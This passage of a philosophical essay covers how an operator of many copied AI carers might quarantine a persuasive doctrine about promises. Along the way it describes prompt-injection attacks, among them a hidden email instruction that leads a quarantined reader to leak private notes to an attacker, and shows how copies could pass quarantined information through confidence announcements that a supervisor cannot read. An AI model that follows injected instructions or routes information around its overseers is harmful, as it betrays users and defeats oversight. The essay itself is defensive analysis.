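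A second panel could watch the first, but its members could only judge the first panel's decisions if they knew what it had heard, so they would need watching too. Some arrangements reduce this problem. Testers could come from different minds, whose weaknesses are less likely to match the carers'. Many testers could each examine a small part of an exposed copy's mind, so that none of them meets the whole argument. *AGI and Lock-in* also suggests that copies doing long research should have supervisors who spend much less time on the subject but must approve every new conclusion.

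Each of these arrangements limits what some of the testers know. The last tester in the chain can know too little about the doctrine to be converted by it, but then also knows too little to judge whether the carers are right about promises. The gatekeeper has to choose how much understanding to give up for safety, and the right amount depends on the idea. A doctrine about promises needs many more compromises of this kind than a formal proof that a computer can check.

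### Readers that forget

Another way to limit the danger is to let a copy understand the doctrine fully, but only for a short time. The operator starts a copy from a saved state, lets it read the text and asks it a few fixed questions. The operator then ends or resets the copy, keeping only the answers. Hanson's sealed safes work on the same principle. Three yes-or-no answers can carry at most eight messages, which is far too few to pass on an argument, although even one answer reveals some information.

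Staged exposure solves a version of a problem that Kenneth Arrow identified in economics. Buyers cannot judge what information is worth until they have seen it, and then they no longer need to pay for it. *Conditional Recall* (2025) models this paradox as a game. A seller who expects a buyer to take the information for nothing keeps it hidden. Buyers then offer only an average price, the sellers with the best information leave, and eventually nothing worth buying is left. If the buyer can arrange to forget the information after refusing to buy it, the seller can safely show it. Similarly, nobody can judge whether the doctrine is safe without learning it, but the gatekeeper's concern is harm rather than theft.

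An operator can make a language model forget a text by deleting it from the model's context, whereas people cannot forget on request. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated marketplace built on this difference, the Information Bazaar, which was stocked with passages from 725 research papers. Each buyer agent received one of 110 questions and a budget. Seller agents answered the buyer's requests with whole passages and their prices. Software narrowed the offers to three, and a language model read these and decided which to buy. The system then erased every passage the buyer rejected. Buyers could use what they had bought to ask further questions before writing an answer. They produced better answers when they could inspect passages before paying than when they saw only details such as titles.

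Sellers in the Bazaar do not have to trust the buyers, because the marketplace controls the buyers' memories, but they do have to trust the marketplace. Similarly, with a short-lived reader, the carers have to trust whoever runs the machine and writes the questions instead of the reader. Instructions also matter for the carers, because Rahaman and colleagues found that the models' choices depended heavily on them. The models often chose more sensibly after staging a debate between one character who wanted the best information and another who argued against overspending.

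*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) points out that more information could improve the decision whether to buy information, so sellers can offer information about the information, and so on. Similarly, a reader might benefit from hearing the doctrine, then the best objection to it, and then the best reply, before answering any questions.

Even with these steps, the reader still answers under the doctrine's influence, so "Should the others hear this?" is a poor question. It would be better to ask whether the reader would now phone the widow's daughter, and to compare its answer with its unexposed twin's. The gatekeeper can interpret that comparison without trusting the reader's judgement.

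### Letting a separate model read untrusted text

Developers of AI agents face a more immediate problem with text that changes its reader. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) explains that in a prompt injection, an agent obeys text it was only supposed to read as data. For example, an email might contain a hidden instruction to forward the user's files. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting such an agent into two model instances. A privileged instance plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, which is left to a quarantined instance that has no tools.

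*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an example in which the privileged model directs the quarantined model to find an email address in a document. The software stores the result under a label, which the privileged model can use to send a message to that address without ever receiving the address itself. Even if the document completely misleads the quarantined model, the privileged model is never exposed to the document's text.

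The reader can still do damage through its answers. *CaMeLoT* (2026) notes that in CaMeL, a later system that builds on Willison's design, hostile text cannot give the planner instructions but can alter the value the reader returns. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a simple failure of the basic version. The planner gives the reader someone's private notes and an attacker's email, and asks for a reply. A hidden instruction makes the reader copy the notes into the reply, which the planner then sends to the attacker. CaMeL guards against this by tagging each value with its origin and checking the tags before any tool acts.

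This protection is stronger than anything a trial can offer the carers, because it does not depend on the reader resisting. It works because the planner needs only a value, such as an address. But carers who want to know whether promises can lapse need the reasons, so a sealed label marked "the doctrine" would not help them. Ordinary software has a milder form of the same problem. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, systems that control the flow of information often relax their own guarantees to stay usable, and a reviewer needs to examine these exceptions.

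### Filtering what every copy learns

Developers can also act earlier, by removing a subject from the training data so that no copy ever learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with biology that could be relevant to weapons. They used a keyword search to flag suspicious documents. The strict version of their filter dropped all of them, which removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. In the milder version, a trained classifier cleared some of the flagged documents for use in the last stage. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed material and about as well on everything else. They also resisted later attempts to teach them the subject, through up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens, or fragments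 of words. Safeguards added after training had lasted less than a tenth as long.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless test subject. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one 7,000th of the computing power. When whole documents were removed, the equivalent figure was about one 30th. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models, and the filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions. A practical obstacle is labelling enormous amounts of text accurately. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) discusses the alternative of confining dangerous knowledge to particular parts of a model during training and removing those parts later.

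It is less clear how long the ignorance lasts. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, found that the advantage of O'Brien's filtered models can vanish or reverse under different conditions, so slow relearning in one test does not prove that a model will stay ignorant. O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could use the missing information well when someone supplied it in the prompt. This limits what filtering can prevent, but it could help a company that keeps control of its model, because the company could open a database on the subject to trusted users only. The instances serving those users would have the knowledge only during the conversation, and every other instance would remain ignorant.

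Filtering therefore suits a population that must not know a precise body of facts, such as how to modify a virus. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works here because only a small share of documents contains such knowledge. It has done much less to prevent general tendencies, such as writing abusive text, and some researchers think that a model may need to understand bad behaviour in order to avoid it. The carers' doctrine is closer to a tendency than to a fact about viruses. It combines three ordinary ideas (promises, wishes and missing information), and any carer who understood them might think of it unaided. To prevent that, the developer would have to remove most of what people have written about keeping one's word, which would probably make the copies worse carers.

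## What a copy that has not heard the argument should do

Before the gatekeeper's trial ends, many of the million carers will probably learn that the doctrine about promises exists. A carer may then have to decide whether to listen when a colleague offers to explain it. It may also have to decide what to believe when its twin, a second copy started from the same saved state that morning, has listened and been convinced.

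A copy that has not heard the argument may have good reason to distrust what the argument would do to it. A theorem in decision theory seems to count against refusing to listen, but it holds only for reasoners who can trust what the argument will do to them. Refusing also looks like a vice, and John Stuart Mill thought that people who never hear their opponents barely understand their own opinions.

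### Good's theorem on free evidence

In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) recounts a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer raised in 1957 about betting on a horse called Eclipse. A bettor may know only that the champion jockey will ride Eclipse, or may know that and much more. Under the theory of probability that Ayer was criticising, each body of evidence gives its own probability that Eclipse will win, and each probability is correct relative to its evidence. Everyone would rather bet using the probability based on more evidence, but the theory does not explain why.

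In a 1967 note, the statistician I. J. Good considered someone who must choose between several acts and can first see the result of an experiment without giving anything up. He showed that, for an ideal reasoner, seeing the result first never lowers the expected utility of the choice, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. It raises expected utility if some possible result would lead the reasoner to choose differently. Frank Ramsey had sketched much the same result in an unpublished manuscript in the 1920s, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

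The proof is short. Call the possible results E1, E2 and so on, and write EU(A | E) for the expected utility of act A given result E. Someone who chooses now has to pick one act to cover every result, so the choice is worth

max over A of [P(E1) × EU(A | E1) + P(E2) × EU(A | E2) + …].

Someone who looks first can pick the best act for each result separately, which is worth

P(E1) × [max over A of EU(A | E1)] + P(E2) × [max over A of EU(A | E2)] + ….

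Looking first cannot be worth less, because anyone who looks can still do what they would have done without looking.

Unlike an experiment, an argument may contain no new facts and only draw attention to what follows from old ones. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms proves that the theorem covers this case too, as long as the reasoner trusts the beliefs it will end up with. Suppose a carer might finish the conversation 70 percent sure of the doctrine. To trust that belief, it must now think that, if it ends up 70 percent sure, the doctrine has a 70 percent chance of being true.

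### When listening pays and when it doesn't

Suppose for the moment that the doctrine is either wholly true or wholly false, and that a carer gives it a 0.2 probability of being true. Adopting it is worth +10 if it is true and −5 if it is false, and not adopting it is worth 0. Adopting it straight away would be worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2, so a carer who cannot find out more should not adopt it. Adopting it would make sense only if the carer's probability were above one third.

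Now the carer has a chance to hear the argument, which convinces copies like this one 90 percent of the time if the doctrine is true and 10 percent of the time if it is false. A carer who adopts the doctrine only if convinced can expect to gain 0.2 × 0.9 × 10 = 1.8 from adopting it when it is true and to lose 0.8 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 from adopting it when it is false. The expected value of hearing the argument is therefore +1.4.

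If the argument convinces 90 percent of the time either way, the expected gain is still 1.8, but the expected loss rises to 0.8 × 0.9 × 5 = 3.6, so hearing the argument leaves the carer worse off by 1.8 on average. The carer breaks even when the rate of false conviction is 45 percent, since 0.8 × 0.45 × 5 = 1.8.

This doesn't contradict Good. An ideal reasoner who knew that the argument was equally convincing whether or not its conclusion was true would ignore its feeling of conviction, stay at 0.2, reject the doctrine and lose nothing. The carer loses because it acts on the feeling. To decide whether to listen, it needs to know how often the argument would convince it if the conclusion were false, and that rate could easily be high. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

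The harm done by a mistaken conversion matters as much as the error rate. If that harm were 50 instead of 5, perhaps because the doctrine called for an irreversible act, the break-even rate would fall to 4.5 percent. If a prompt reset could reduce the harm to 2.5, the rate would rise to 90 percent. A copy can therefore reasonably hear much more if its conversions can be undone, but someone else has to order the reset, because a convert will not want one.

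### Which assumptions fail

Good's proof assumes that the reasoner knows it will update correctly on what it learns and then choose the best act. Skyrms gives an example where this assumption fails. A prisoner of Khan, the *Star Trek* villain, is about to receive a "mindworm" that will make them believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. Evidence would harm this prisoner's decisions even if getting it took no effort. A persuasive false doctrine is a milder case, because the carer can follow every step of the argument and still give the conclusion far more weight than it deserves.

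The proof also assumes that gathering information does not change the thing being investigated. In an Abbott and Costello film that Skyrms mentions, Costello has to keep a match dry, and checks it by lighting it. Similarly, carers could spoil their clients' trust by trying the doctrine out on them to see whether that trust would survive.

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, adds cases in which someone who updates and chooses without error can still have good reason to refuse free information. Someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography might refuse a plot summary because knowing who the villain is would spoil the novel. In another case, a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes you would take if you had no information about them, and has put a dollar in that box and nothing in the other. Someone who has seen the boxes then offers you a note naming the full one,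 and you think the note is 90 percent likely to be right. You will get the dollar if you leave the note unread, but if you read it you will follow it, and your chance of getting the dollar will fall to 90 percent.

The case of the boxes assumes that people should judge acts by what they cause, which not all decision theorists accept. It also relies on a psychologist who can predict people's choices, which is far-fetched among humans. But an operator can find out which box a copied mind would take by running a duplicate and watching. Copies may therefore often benefit from being predicted correctly, and a copy that has heard something new is harder to predict.

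According to the philosopher Wheeler, the orthodox response is that learning has a hidden downside in supposed exceptions like these. The plot summary spoils some of the reader's suspense, and the argument exposes the carer to a risk of false conversion. That seems a fair description, but the carer still has to decide whether the evidence is worth the risk.

The figure of 0.2 is also too precise. Few people could give an exact probability that a religion or moral doctrine is true, and a carer might say only that it lies between 0.05 and 0.4. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows that Good's theorem does not extend to reasoners with imprecise beliefs, given the plausible existing theories of how they should decide.

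A copy may rationally refuse to listen if it expects that the argument would be too likely to convince it even if the conclusion were false. But it needs a reason to expect this beyond disliking the conclusion.

### The dogmatism paradox

If a carer could refuse simply because they know that the doctrine is false, then anyone who knows a claim could ignore all evidence against it. Saul Kripke presented the argument for this strange conclusion in a 1972 lecture, and *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) sets out the version he eventually published. Suppose you know some claim, and you care only about keeping true beliefs and avoiding false ones. If the claim is true, any evidence against it is misleading, meaning that it points to a false conclusion. You can work this out, so you know that any evidence against the claim is misleading. If you let such evidence influence you, you will lose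 a true belief or gain a false one. You should therefore resolve now to ignore it.

Each step looks harmless, but together they would allow people to ignore all criticism of anything they know. An operator of copied minds who knew that a doctrine was false could enforce the resolution on every copy by blocking arguments for the doctrine and resetting any copy that had heard one.

Gilbert Harman, who introduced the paradox into print in 1973, replied that new evidence can destroy knowledge. A carer who hears a strong argument for the doctrine may no longer know that the doctrine is false. If so, it no longer knows that the argument is misleading and has no right to ignore it. Salow (2024) explains in *Fallibility and Dogmatism* that this shows why the carer should not ignore the argument after hearing it, but not why it shouldn't take precautions beforehand, while it still knows the doctrine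 is false. Quarantine is one such precaution, as is taking a pill that prevents a change of mind or staying away from everyone who disagrees.

One response to the rest of the puzzle is that almost everything we know has some chance of being false. A carer can then weigh the small chance that the argument is right against the larger chance that it misleads, and Good's theorem usually implies that the carer should listen. Salow objects that this response makes it hard to explain how knowledge can guide action at all, and offers another that does not depend on probabilities.

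Salow points out that it is hard to be justified in believing a claim while also believing that a particular book would give you strong evidence against it, because expecting the book to be compelling already gives you a reason to doubt the claim. A dogmatist can say only that the book might contain such evidence, and that reading it could therefore do harm but no good. Salow tests this reasoning on a suitcase that you pick up and judge to weigh between 12 and 18 kilograms. Someone offers to tell you whether it weighs more than 17.5. A dogmatist would decline, because a "yes" would weaken your belief that the case weighs less than 18. But if the answer would be "yes", your estimate was far off, and you have little reason to think that the case weighs less than 18 kilograms or that you would be better off still believing it.

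The same applies to the carer. It may be sure that the doctrine is false, and so see being talked out of that belief as a loss. It should ask whether this would still be a loss if the case for the doctrine turned out to be strong, and it has no good reason to think so.

Salow assumes that people will respond rationally to evidence, and notes that avoiding evidence need not be dogmatic when they expect to respond irrationally. This justifies quarantine in a narrow set of cases, because a copy can have good reason to refuse to hear an argument that would probably convince it even if the conclusion were false. Knowing that the conclusion is false is a poor reason to refuse. A gatekeeper that expects an argument to persuade most copies should also say whether it would persuade them by good reasoning. If it would, the gatekeeper already has evidence that its own view is wrong.

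*Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* takes the opposite view, accepting that people may be dogmatic about what they know. It defends this by distinguishing two senses of "should". Bernadette is gravely ill and doesn't know that the cup in front of her contains a cure. In one sense she should drink it, although nothing she knows gives her a reason to. In the same sense, people who know something and care only about having true beliefs should ignore the evidence against it. But a copy can act only on what it can tell about its own situation, and knowing something feels much the same as wrongly thinking you know it. If a million copies share a mistaken belief and all ignore the evidence against it, none of them will discover the mistake.

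### Fantl's defence of closed-mindedness

The philosopher Jeremy Fantl extends the dogmatist conclusion to live controversies such as vaccines, global warming and the existence of God. Being open-minded towards an argument, Fantl explains, means being willing to become less confident if you spend time on it, find every step compelling and cannot find a flaw (Fantl 2024, *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*). Fantl thinks people sometimes should not be open-minded in this sense.

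The reasoning starts from the claim that you can still know something when you cannot find the flaw in an argument against it. Zeno argued that nothing moves, and people who have never found his mistake still know that things move. Fantl adds that if something you know gives you a decisive reason to act in some way, you should act that way. If an argument is misleading, that is normally a decisive reason not to be persuaded by it. So if you know that a conclusion is false, and therefore that the argument for it is misleading, you should disregard the argument.

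Fantl also thinks that ignorance of a subject can make it easier to hold on to what you know. Amateurs should expect bad arguments in an unfamiliar field to look flawless to them, so they learn very little when one does. Suppose an expert finds no flaw in 90 percent of the sound arguments in a field and 10 percent of the unsound ones. A sound argument is then nine times as likely as an unsound one to look flawless to the expert. An amateur who finds no flaw in 90 percent of either kind learns nothing about whether an argument is sound from failing to find a flaw in it.

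Nathan Ballantyne, a philosopher who has discussed the book with Fantl, objects that this is little comfort to an amateur who thinks about it. The amateur can reason that they are keeping their opinion only because they never did the work that might have forced them to change it. A population of copies has a partial answer that a single person lacks. It can have one copy study the subject for years while the others do their jobs, though that copy may end up no longer thinking much like the rest.

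Ballantyne's other worry is harder to answer. The advice applies only to people who know, and in a controversy people usually disagree about who knows. Fantl grants that the advice is complete only for someone who can work out whether they know. The advice is then mainly a constraint on critics, who cannot admit that a carer knows the doctrine is false and still blame the carer for being unmoved. It does not help a carer who gives the doctrine a probability of 0.2 and so does not know whether it is true.

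A carer might instead listen with its mind made up, out of curiosity or to win its twin back. *The Limitations of the Open Mind* warns that such engagement is often manipulative or insincere, and ineffective. In replying to critics, Fantl says that people stop taking you seriously once they see that nothing they say could change your mind, and that the only way to prevent this is to hide it from them. Hiding it would be especially hard for a carer talking to a twin that shared all its habits until that morning.

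### Epistemic learned helplessness

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, reaches a similar policy by doubting the listener's judgement instead of trusting its knowledge. In his Slate Star Codex post *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, he recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes, and finding the case obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed obviously correct too, as did the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, several of whom were almost as persuasive as Velikovsky. Their theories contradicted one another, so most of them had to be wrong however convincing they sounded.

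Alexander concluded that in a field like this, an argument's power to convince was no evidence that it was correct, and that it was best to keep one's existing opinion and go along with the professors. The carer is in the same position when the argument convinces 90 percent of the time whether or not it is correct. Alexander thinks most people are in that position on most subjects and are right to refuse to be argued into anything strange. The danger is greatest for clever people who have never been harmed by believing a bad argument. Alexander suggests this may help explain why a surprising number of terrorists have been engineers.

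Reading several cranks also lets one estimate the rate of false conviction without knowing who is right. Suppose a gatekeeper collects ten doctrines that contradict one another, has a skilled advocate argue for each one to a different fresh copy, and finds that nine of the ten copies convert. At most one doctrine is true, so at least eight of the conversions were to false doctrines, and the rate of false conviction in this sample is at least eight in nine. This test is cleaner than Alexander's reading was, because each copy hears only one of the doctrines. The result would apply to the doctrine about promises only if its advocates were about as skilful and the subject about as hard to judge.

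The best objection to learned helplessness is that it protects whatever a person happened to believe first. Alexander notes that in some circles the claim that astrology doesn't work sounds weird, and people there would resist it for the same reason that others resist Velikovsky. He also concedes that people who never learn to be helpless are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but are the only ones who can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. Human societies produce such people by accident. A population copied from one cautious mind might contain none, so it would need to deliberately let a few copies take strange arguments seriously. That is a reason for staged exposure even where most copies are right not to listen.

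### Trusting a twin that came back convinced

Suppose the carer has not heard the argument, but its twin has and is convinced. If the argument convinces 90 percent of the time when the doctrine is true and 10 percent when it is false, the twin's conversion is nine times as likely if the doctrine is true. The carer began with odds of 1 to 4, so it should move to 9 to 4, a probability of 0.69. That is well above the one third it needs. If the argument convinces 90 percent of the time whether or not the doctrine is true, the conversion is no evidence about the doctrine, and the carer should stay at 0.2.

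| Rate of false conviction | Value of hearing the argument and adopting the doctrine if convinced | Probability of the doctrine after a twin converts | Value of treating the twin's reaction as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +1.4 | 0.69 | +1.4 |
| 45% | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 90% | −1.8 | 0.20 | 0 |

The figures in the last column never fall below zero. The carer can weigh its twin's reaction as evidence with its own judgement intact, so Good's theorem applies to the reaction even when it does not apply to the argument. If the twin's reaction is as reliable as the carer's own would have been, the carer gains as much from the report as it would have gained from listening, and risks less. However, a carer that accepts the doctrine on its twin's word understands it less well, and may not know how to apply it to a promise that the twin never mentioned.

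In practice, the twin will report how confident it is in its new view, for example 95 percent, and the carer has to decide how much of that confidence to share. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule for a closely related question, how far people should trust their own future opinions. Under his reflection principle, your present probability for a claim, conditional on your later giving it probability r, should be r, or P_now(A | P_later(A) = r) = r. Skyrms found that the theorem needs essentially this kind of trust. An exposed twin's opinion is a good guide to what the carer would think if it heard the argument, so a carer that followed the principle and learned that its twin was 95 percent sure would become 95 percent sure too.

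Van Fraassen's main argument is that a bookmaker can offer people who violate the principle bets, some now and some later, that each look fair at the time but together are certain to lose them money.

David Christensen replied in 1991 with the example of a drug that makes people confident they can fly. Suppose you have just swallowed it and know what it does. You can predict that in an hour you will be almost certain you can fly, so under the reflection principle you should be almost certain now, which is plainly wrong. Christensen also questioned the betting argument. A bookmaker could profit in the same way from a husband and wife who disagree, by betting with each of them separately, but nobody would conclude that married couples must agree about everything. Two copies that share a bank account are like the couple. They may have a practical reason to coordinate their bets, but neither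 is irrational for disagreeing with the other.

In *Distorted Reflection* (2009), R. A. Briggs explained why the betting argument fails here. Some sure losses expose a contradiction in a person's present opinions, but in a case like the drug the loss comes from self-doubt, which can be reasonable. Briggs argued that the reflection principle holds for people who are certain they will learn only truths and update on them correctly, and that everyone else should correct a future opinion for the distortion they expect in it. A carer whose twin is 95 percent sure should therefore subtract 26 percentage points if the rate of false conviction is 10 percent, and 75 points if it is 90 percent.

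Someone has to estimate the distortion, and it is best to do so before anyone hears the argument. A carer that decides to listen could first write down a limit on how confident it will let itself become. This protects the carer only while it keeps to the limit, and a good enough argument might include reasons to ignore it.

### Whether an exposed twin is still a peer

Philosophers call someone your "epistemic peer" on a question if they are as well informed about it as you are and as good at thinking about it. In a standard example, also from Christensen, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic each work out their share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Each should become much less sure of their own answer, because neither has any special reason to think the other made the mistake.

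The twins were clearly peers that morning. By the afternoon, one of them knew more about the doctrine, but its judgement may have become worse. It was no longer a peer, and it could deserve either more trust than before or less.

On Adam Elga's account of disagreement, you should judge who is likely to be right by what you would have said before the dispute began, setting aside your reasoning about the disputed question. Before the trial, the carer could have estimated the probability that the doctrine was true if its twin listened and converted. That probability is 0.69 or 0.2, depending on the rate of false conviction. The carer may lower it if the twin shows one of the signs of value drift that the examiners look for, or is plainly exhausted. But the carer may not lower the estimate just because it finds the twin's new belief absurd, since that would let it win every dispute by default.

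Thomas Kelly objects that views of this kind overlook what the evidence supports. If one friend added up the bill correctly and the other made a mistake, the friend who got it right has better grounds and need not move as far toward the other's answer. Kelly may well be right about the exposed twin. If that twin has understood a sound proof, it has little reason to give it up because someone who has not read it has doubts. But the unexposed carer cannot use this advice, because it has not seen the proof and the twin would be just as confident if it had been fooled.

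The number of converted twins is weaker evidence than it seems, because copies may react alike. If two exposed copies reacted independently and both converted, the odds at a 10 percent rate of false conviction would rise to 81 to 4, a probability of 0.95. If the copies are so alike that one's conversion guarantees the other's, the probability stays at 0.69 however many convert. A carer surrounded by a thousand convinced copies of itself may therefore have little more evidence than it got from the first. At the same error rate, a single twin that listened and remained unconvinced should lower the probability from 0.2 to about 0.03. A gatekeeper that passed on only the conversions, or only the refusals, would therefore mislead the carers even if every report were true.

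### Whether a better-informed self has authority over values

All these calculations treat the doctrine as true or false and assume that the carer wants the same things before and after hearing it. Good's theorem also assumes fixed preferences, because it uses one set of them to compare choosing with the evidence and choosing without it. If the argument changes what carers want, a converted twin may count its conversion as a gain of 10 while the unexposed carer counts it as a loss of 5, and further facts about the world may not settle which of them is right.

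According to one popular view in ethics, the better-informed copy should have the final say. This view holds that you should value what an idealised version of you would value if it started with your attitudes and then learned everything relevant. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has long been drawn to the view but doubts that it can provide a standard with real authority. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's favourite world contains intricate patterns of light bouncing off tiny machines, which are apparently not conscious and compute something that present-day Joe has no concept for. Galaxy Joe warns that choosing a field of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake, and present-day Joe cannot tell whether this is wisdom or galaxy Joe's values have become alien to his own.

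A smaller example is closer to the carers' position. An altruist learns that a certain novel reliably turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no false statements or errors of logic. The altruist would regard the book as a revelation after reading it, but beforehand it looks like brainwashing. The altruist can predict the conversion perfectly and still not know whether to read the novel, because the prediction doesn't show which description is correct.

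One test, which Carlsmith discussed with Shulman, is whether the same method of persuasion would have worked for any conclusion. If an orator could have convinced you of the opposite just as easily, that counts against the orator's influence. The experiment with ten incompatible doctrines is a test of this sort. But people also grow attached to whichever town they were born in, and few think this makes the attachment worthless. Some manipulation may also pass the test because it works only with its particular content.

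Asking the converted copy whether it approves of the change doesn't help, because someone brainwashed into devotion to making paperclips would approve too. Asking the unexposed copy lets it use its present values to reject any change to them. It could instead ask what it would decide after longer thought, but then it has to choose who does the thinking, for how long and in what order they hear the arguments, and different choices may lead to different values. Carlsmith imagines a civilisation of ghostly copies of himself that explores such questions for him, with many copies supervising any explorer whose experiment might lead it badly astray. He would trust their early reports a great deal, but he would trust them less as the copies grew stranger. Eventually, deciding whether to follow them would be a choice about who to be rather than a discovery of what he had valued all along.

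If that is right, a converted twin is an adviser whom the carer may overrule. People who believe that moral facts hold whatever anyone thinks will disagree, because on their view the twin may have discovered something true about promises. The carer can then go back to asking how often such arguments convince copies of moral falsehoods, but that will be hard to find out because there is no agreed list of moral truths to check against.

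Carlsmith also distinguishes two ways of deferring to minds that understand much more than we do. With concrete deference, we already have a question, such as which drugs would work against a cancer, and expect them to have a better answer. With sublime deference, we expect them to think in concepts we lack, about questions we could not ask. The converted twin may ask for both kinds. If it says that falls like the widow's often lead to a second, fatal one, the carer can defer to it as it would to a doctor. If the twin says that most clients, once they understand this, want their daughters to know, the carer can check that against values it already has. But if the twin says that it now sees what a promise really is and cannot explain it to anyone who has not heard the doctrine, the carer cannot check the claim and can base its trust only on what it knows about the process that changed its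 twin.

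## How an idea gets past a quarantine

The gatekeeper has quarantined the text of the doctrine about promises and every carer known to have heard it, but the belief may still spread. Other carers may adopt it because they learn what the exposed copies concluded, or look for it because it is forbidden. An exposed copy may tell others about it, and an unexposed one may think of the same argument independently. AI models can also pick up one another's traits from data that seems unrelated to those traits. A gatekeeper can narrow most of these routes, but nobody can stop unexposed copies from thinking of the argument themselves.

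### Conclusions without reasons

A trial is meant to reach a verdict, so some information about the exposed copies' opinion has to leave the quarantine. Game theorists have studied how much two people can learn from each other when they share only how confident they are.

In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two people cannot agree to disagree if they start with the same probabilities for everything and update correctly on whatever they privately learn. If their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

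If it is common knowledge that the first person puts the probability of the event at 40 percent, then that person would have reached 40 percent whatever they had privately seen, within the range of possibilities that common knowledge leaves open. The probability of the event over that whole range is an average of these figures, so it is also 40 percent. The same reasoning applies to the second person, whose figure must therefore be 40 percent too.

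Aumann's theorem describes two people who have already reached common knowledge. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982), showed how they can get there. If each person could have learned only finitely many different things, they can take turns announcing their current probability and revising it based on what they hear. After finitely many turns they will settle on the same probability, though they may base it on quite different information.

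Suppose there are nine equally likely ways the world might be, numbered 1 to 9, and the doctrine is right only in states 3 and 4. The true state is 1, so the doctrine is wrong. An exposed carer can tell which of three groups the true state belongs to: {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} or {7, 8, 9}. An unexposed carer can tell whether it belongs to {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} or {9}. Each knows which groups the other can distinguish, but neither says which group the true state is in. They only announce how likely they think the doctrine is to be right.

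| Speaker | Announcement | What the announcement rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed carer | 1/3 | States 7, 8 and 9, where it would have said 0 |
| Unexposed carer | 1/2 | States 5 and 6, where it would have said 0 |
| Exposed carer | 1/3 | State 4, where it would now have said 1 |
| Unexposed carer | 1/3 | Nothing more |

The unexposed carer drops from 1/2 to 1/3 without hearing any reasons. It does so because of the exposed carer's second announcement, which only repeats the first. If the state were 4, the exposed carer would have started with {4, 5, 6} and become certain once the reply ruled out 5 and 6. Since the exposed carer did not become certain, the unexposed carer can rule out state 4.

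Here the unexposed carer also ends up knowing exactly what the exposed one knew, that the state is 1, 2 or 3. In other cases the exchange conveys nothing. A LessWrong review of the 1982 paper, also called *We Can't Disagree Forever*, gives an example in which Alice and Bob each roll a fair die in private. Each thinks there is a one in six chance that the two rolls match. They learn nothing by repeating this figure to each other, although either could settle the question by revealing their roll. So a rule that lets copies share how confident they are but not why may let through all of the quarantined information or none of it, depending on what the copies know.

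A supervisor who reads the messages between two copies cannot tell whether one is learning from the other or giving in to it. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) construct a conversation in which two people announce a probability of 1/4 four times between them and then both announce 3/4. Most of the repeated announcements rule out possibilities, but a supervisor would see only two copies agreeing with each other. The paper also proves that any finite sequence of announcements, however wildly the opinions swing, could come from two perfectly rational people, unless one claims complete certainty and the other does not immediately agree.

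Copies satisfy one of Aumann's assumptions unusually well. Two carers started from the same saved state that morning began with the same probabilities for everything, which is rare for two strangers. Other assumptions are much less realistic. An ideal reasoner already sees everything that follows from what it knows, so it could learn nothing from a pure argument, but the exposed carer has heard mostly argument. The argument may also have changed how that carer weighs evidence, in which case the two carers no longer share the same starting probabilities. And if they disagree about what to value, there may be no fact for their probabilities to converge on.

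Each party also has to know exactly what the other might have learned. *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement* says that a single mistake about this can wreck the process, and that telling each other what they know is much easier for people. An unexposed carer would need a list of all the arguments its twin could have heard, which the quarantine is meant to withhold. Geanakoplos adds that real people tend to take a message at face value and often fail to notice when nothing happens. Most would miss what the exposed carer's second "1/3" implied.

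Real copies would therefore seldom reason their way to agreement as ideal ones would. They could still defer to each other, because a carer who thinks such arguments rarely convince copies of falsehoods would treat a twin's conversion as evidence for the doctrine. The gatekeeper can limit this leak by releasing a single verdict at the end of the trial and allowing no replies. Keeping the verdict entirely secret would make the trial pointless, because the gatekeeper could not act on it. Even releasing the doctrine would tell the carers that the trial went well.

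### What the carers learn from a ban

The carers may also notice that some colleagues are missing and that nobody in charge will discuss promises. They can work out from this that an idea about promises exists and that the gatekeeper expects it to persuade them.

The best-known example of a ban that backfired is that of Roko's basilisk, the thought experiment about a punishing AI. In July 2010 a user called Roko posted it on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Roko reasoned that the prospect of punishment would make people work harder to create the AI. The threat could influence only people who had thought of it, so merely reading the post seemed dangerous. Yudkowsky replied angrily, deleted the post and banned the subject for about five years.

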